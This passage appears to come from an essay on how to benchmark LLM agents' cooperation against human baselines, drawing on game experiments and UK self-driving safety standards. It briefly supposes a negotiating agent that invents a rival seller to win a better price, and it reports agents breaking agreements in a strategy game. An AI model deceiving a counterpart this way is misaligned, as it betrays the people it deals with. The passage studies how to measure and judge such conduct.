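Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did, but gave only six punishments for every 100 rewards, while people punished more often than they rewarded. These models are now old, so the table is weak evidence about current agents, but it still shows how two groups can reach similar contribution levels in different ways.

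The method matters once the rules change. A player who contributes nothing while everyone else contributes everything gains about 15.4 tokens:

20 × (1 − 1.6/7) ≈ 15.4

If the six others each spend one token on punishment, the free rider loses 18 tokens and is worse off. To get the same effect with rewards, the players have to give each contributor at least 15.4 tokens more than they give a free rider. They can do this with 20 tokens each. If they had only 5 each, a contributor would receive at most 5 on average, which is too little, but one token of punishment from each player would still work. A group that relies on rewards could therefore stop cooperating after a change that would barely affect a group of people.

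Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared models with people in a large prisoner's dilemma. In one version, 625 players on a grid each chose one action per round towards all four of their neighbours. Of nine models, the researchers mainly studied a version of Llama 4, which came closest to the human average.

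In both groups, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then settled. The averages matched only roughly: people cooperated 36.8% of the time and the model 29.1%. The spread among players differed much more between the groups. The standard deviation was 17 percentage points for people but only 7 for copies of the model, so the model's groups had fewer very generous and very selfish players.

The model also responded to its neighbours differently from people. After cooperating, its chance of cooperating again differed from people's by 39 percentage points, averaged across different numbers of cooperating neighbours. After defecting, its response to its neighbours was the opposite of people's. Replacing a fifth of the model's copies with players who chose at random reduced the first difference to 25 points, so a lack of human randomness does not explain the whole mismatch.

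Suppose one agent cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and 20% of the time after its partner defects, while a second agent does the reverse. With a partner who cooperates half the time, both agents cooperate 50% of the time, so a test with that partner would score them equally. If the partner starts cooperating 90% of the time, the first agent's rate rises to 74% and the second's falls to 26%.

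Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, warns researchers not to assume that a model that gives human-like answers works the way people do. A benchmark doesn't need agents to work like people, and a group that cooperates without punishing anyone may be more pleasant to belong to. But people can often predict how a colleague will behave in a new situation from how that colleague behaved in an earlier one. A human-level score doesn't justify the same prediction about an agent, so testers need to test the agent again under different conditions.

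### Measuring against what was possible

The rescaled joint payoff described earlier can serve as a standard without human data, because it measures the share of the attainable gain that the parties achieved. In the public goods game, each player earns 40 tokens if nobody contributes and 52 if everybody contributes everything. On this scale, GPT-4o's groups achieved 67% of the attainable gain and Llama-3.3-70B's achieved 57%, although Llama matched people's contributions and GPT-4o contributed much less. Llama's contributions should have earned each player about 51 tokens, but each punishment destroys four tokens, and even a few punishments apparently lowered each player's earnings by about four tokens a round. With only five runs per model, GPT-4o's lead could be due to chance.

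The best argument for this standard is that human failings don't lower it. If people achieve 60% of the attainable gain, an agent that achieves 70% has passed them but still has room to improve. The standard also needs no participants, so testers can apply it to thousands of situations.

Under this measure, the parties can still reach the maximum through an unfair split or a lie. The tester must also know the maximum. In a simulated car sale, the designer sets the lowest price the owner would accept, but a real owner keeps that price secret. In *Cooperate to Compete*, exactly one of the four players wins, so cooperation cannot increase the total number of wins, and there is no joint gain to measure.

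Partners who always defect are another problem. A designer could judge the agent against the best joint payoff possible with such a partner, but in the earlier prisoner's dilemma the agent can reach that payoff only by letting the partner exploit it in every round.

### Duties that come with the role

Another standard is whether the agent did what someone in its role owes each person involved. The dealer's chatbot owes the dealer a good price and the owner the truth, but it does not owe the owner its highest offer. An agent that mediates between the two would owe both the same effort.

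This standard distinguishes hard bargaining from lying, which the attainable gain does not. It also does not weaken when many people neglect their duties. Developers already publish similar rules, so testers can check whether agents follow them.

It is hard to decide what the duties are. Earp and colleagues stress that their model describes what people expect of each other and does not show that those expectations are right. Expectations also differ between places. Neighbours in a rural Chinese farming community may look after each other without keeping track of favours, while neighbours in a city apartment block may owe each other very little. Expectations also change over time, as when doctors stopped telling patients what to do and began to share decisions with them.

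Some agents will also have roles that no person has had. Copies of one model might act for both the buyer and the seller of a house. A human agent who represented both would have a conflict of interest, partly because they could not forget what each client had told them. Separate copies may keep each client's secrets, but they may share bargaining habits that could favour one side. Existing professional rules do not settle whether this arrangement is acceptable.

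### A careful and competent person

British law on self-driving vehicles instead compares the machine with an idealised person. Section 2 of the United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. The section was not yet in force in August 2026.

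The government published draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation that, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, was due to close on 9 September 2026. The paper recalls three standards that the Law Commissions, the bodies that review British law, had considered:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
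- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

The Department for Transport points out that average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so a careful and competent driver is safer than average. An average can also be too easy to beat. The paper cites research by Waymo, which found that its driverless cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles in the United States.

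The department decided against a numerical target such as "x% fewer collisions" because early deployments would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met it, and because safety varies between types of road. The draft instead lists ten principles, such as behaving predictably and not disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. Any comparison data should come from unimpaired, undistracted drivers who follow the rules.

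A benchmark of cooperation could similarly compare agents with a careful and competent negotiator. Such a standard would keep the useful part of a human standard, that people can picture it, without copying the average person's mistakes. It would also be worth borrowing the Act's aim for road safety as a whole, because ten thousand assistants could each book restaurants as considerately as a careful person and still make it harder to get a table. A benchmark cannot measure this effect before agents are in use, but someone could monitor it afterwards, as the government must do each year for vehicles.

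The idealised person is much harder to define for negotiation than for driving. Britain has a driving test and the Highway Code, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering an even more specific definition, a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner. No licence or code covers everyone who negotiates the price of a car. If a tester took the students in Wang and colleagues' experiment and removed all who had broken an agreement, the rest would have a perfect record only because of the tester's rule about whom to remove. The tester might as well use that rule as the standard, without referring to the students.

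An average can hide differences that matter, even when the comparison group is well chosen. The safety charity RoSPA warned the government of this risk in aggregate comparisons with human drivers, because driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions. Similarly, a negotiator who is careful with wealthy customers and careless with poor ones could look competent on average.

### Asking the people affected

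A designer could also let the people who deal with an agent decide whether its conduct is acceptable. They are affected by that conduct and may object to things the designer never considered, such as a polite chatbot wasting their time. If they won't deal with an agent, it cannot cooperate with them, whatever its score on other measures.

Research on self-driving vehicles suggests that the standard itself affects public acceptance. Participants in the department's six workshops moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and were more accepting when they understood that it was higher than average. A survey by DG Cities, also cited in the consultation, found that requiring more than this could significantly increase public support.

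But DG Cities also found that messages about vehicles' safety features worked better than messages about human error. Both messages could describe the same vehicle, so a company could raise its acceptance score by changing its advertising. Experience with agents may shift opinion too. Earp and colleagues suggest that people who get used to an agent's endless patience may come to expect it of other people, who would then seem worse.

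People also cannot object to what they don't know. A car owner who believes in a rival seller the agent invented may be satisfied with the deal. After the deal, a tester could show participants the agent's instructions and messages, then ask whether they accept how it treated them. Someone would need to separately ask people who never meet the agent, such as diners who find every restaurant full.

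The table applies the standards to the earlier car sale, in which both sides gain at any price between $30,000 and $34,000.

| Standard | Pays $30,500 after honest bargaining | Pays $30,500 after inventing a rival seller | Pays $36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average salesman | Depends on how salesmen bargain | Could pass if salesmen often lie | Fails if salesmen rarely overpay |
| Share of attainable gain | Full marks | Full marks | Full marks |
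| Duties of the role | Passes | Fails the owner | Fails the dealer |
| Careful and competent salesman | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Acceptance by the owner | Uncertain | Probably passes unless the owner finds out | Passes |

Only two benchmarks, the duties of the role and the careful and competent salesman, give the right answer in all three cases, and both do so because somebody has already decided that salesmen shouldn't lie or overpay. That decision needs its own defence, and the attainable gain and the views of those affected can help to test it, for example by showing that a duty makes everybody worse off.

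### Floor, target or unit of description

A designer who rejects the average person as the standard can still use figures on human cooperation as a floor, a target or a unit of description. The objections above do not apply equally to all three uses.

If human cooperation sets only a minimum, an agent that does better than people still passes. Such a minimum protects customers from worse treatment when a company replaces its staff with AI agents. The Department for Transport uses its standard of a careful and competent driver this way. But in *Cooperate to Compete*, a human minimum would let an agent break a third of its agreements. Where people behave badly, the designer needs a minimum that doesn't depend on their behavior.

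If a developer treats the rate at which people keep agreements as a target, a model that exceeds it has missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 12 percentage points more of its agreements than people did, so the developer would have to train it to break about 12 more in every 100. This makes sense for a user simulator, which has to reproduce people's faults to be realistic, but not for an agent that people have to rely on.

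A human score can be used simply to help readers understand an agent's score. Buyers of steam engines used horsepower to judge how many horses an engine could replace, not how strong an engine should be. Few readers will know whether keeping 78% of agreements in a game of conquest is good, but they can compare it with the 65% kept by people who started from the same positions. This comparison doesn't assume that people are admirable or that agents should be like them, but the designer needs to report who the people were, whom they played against and what happened to those who broke their word.
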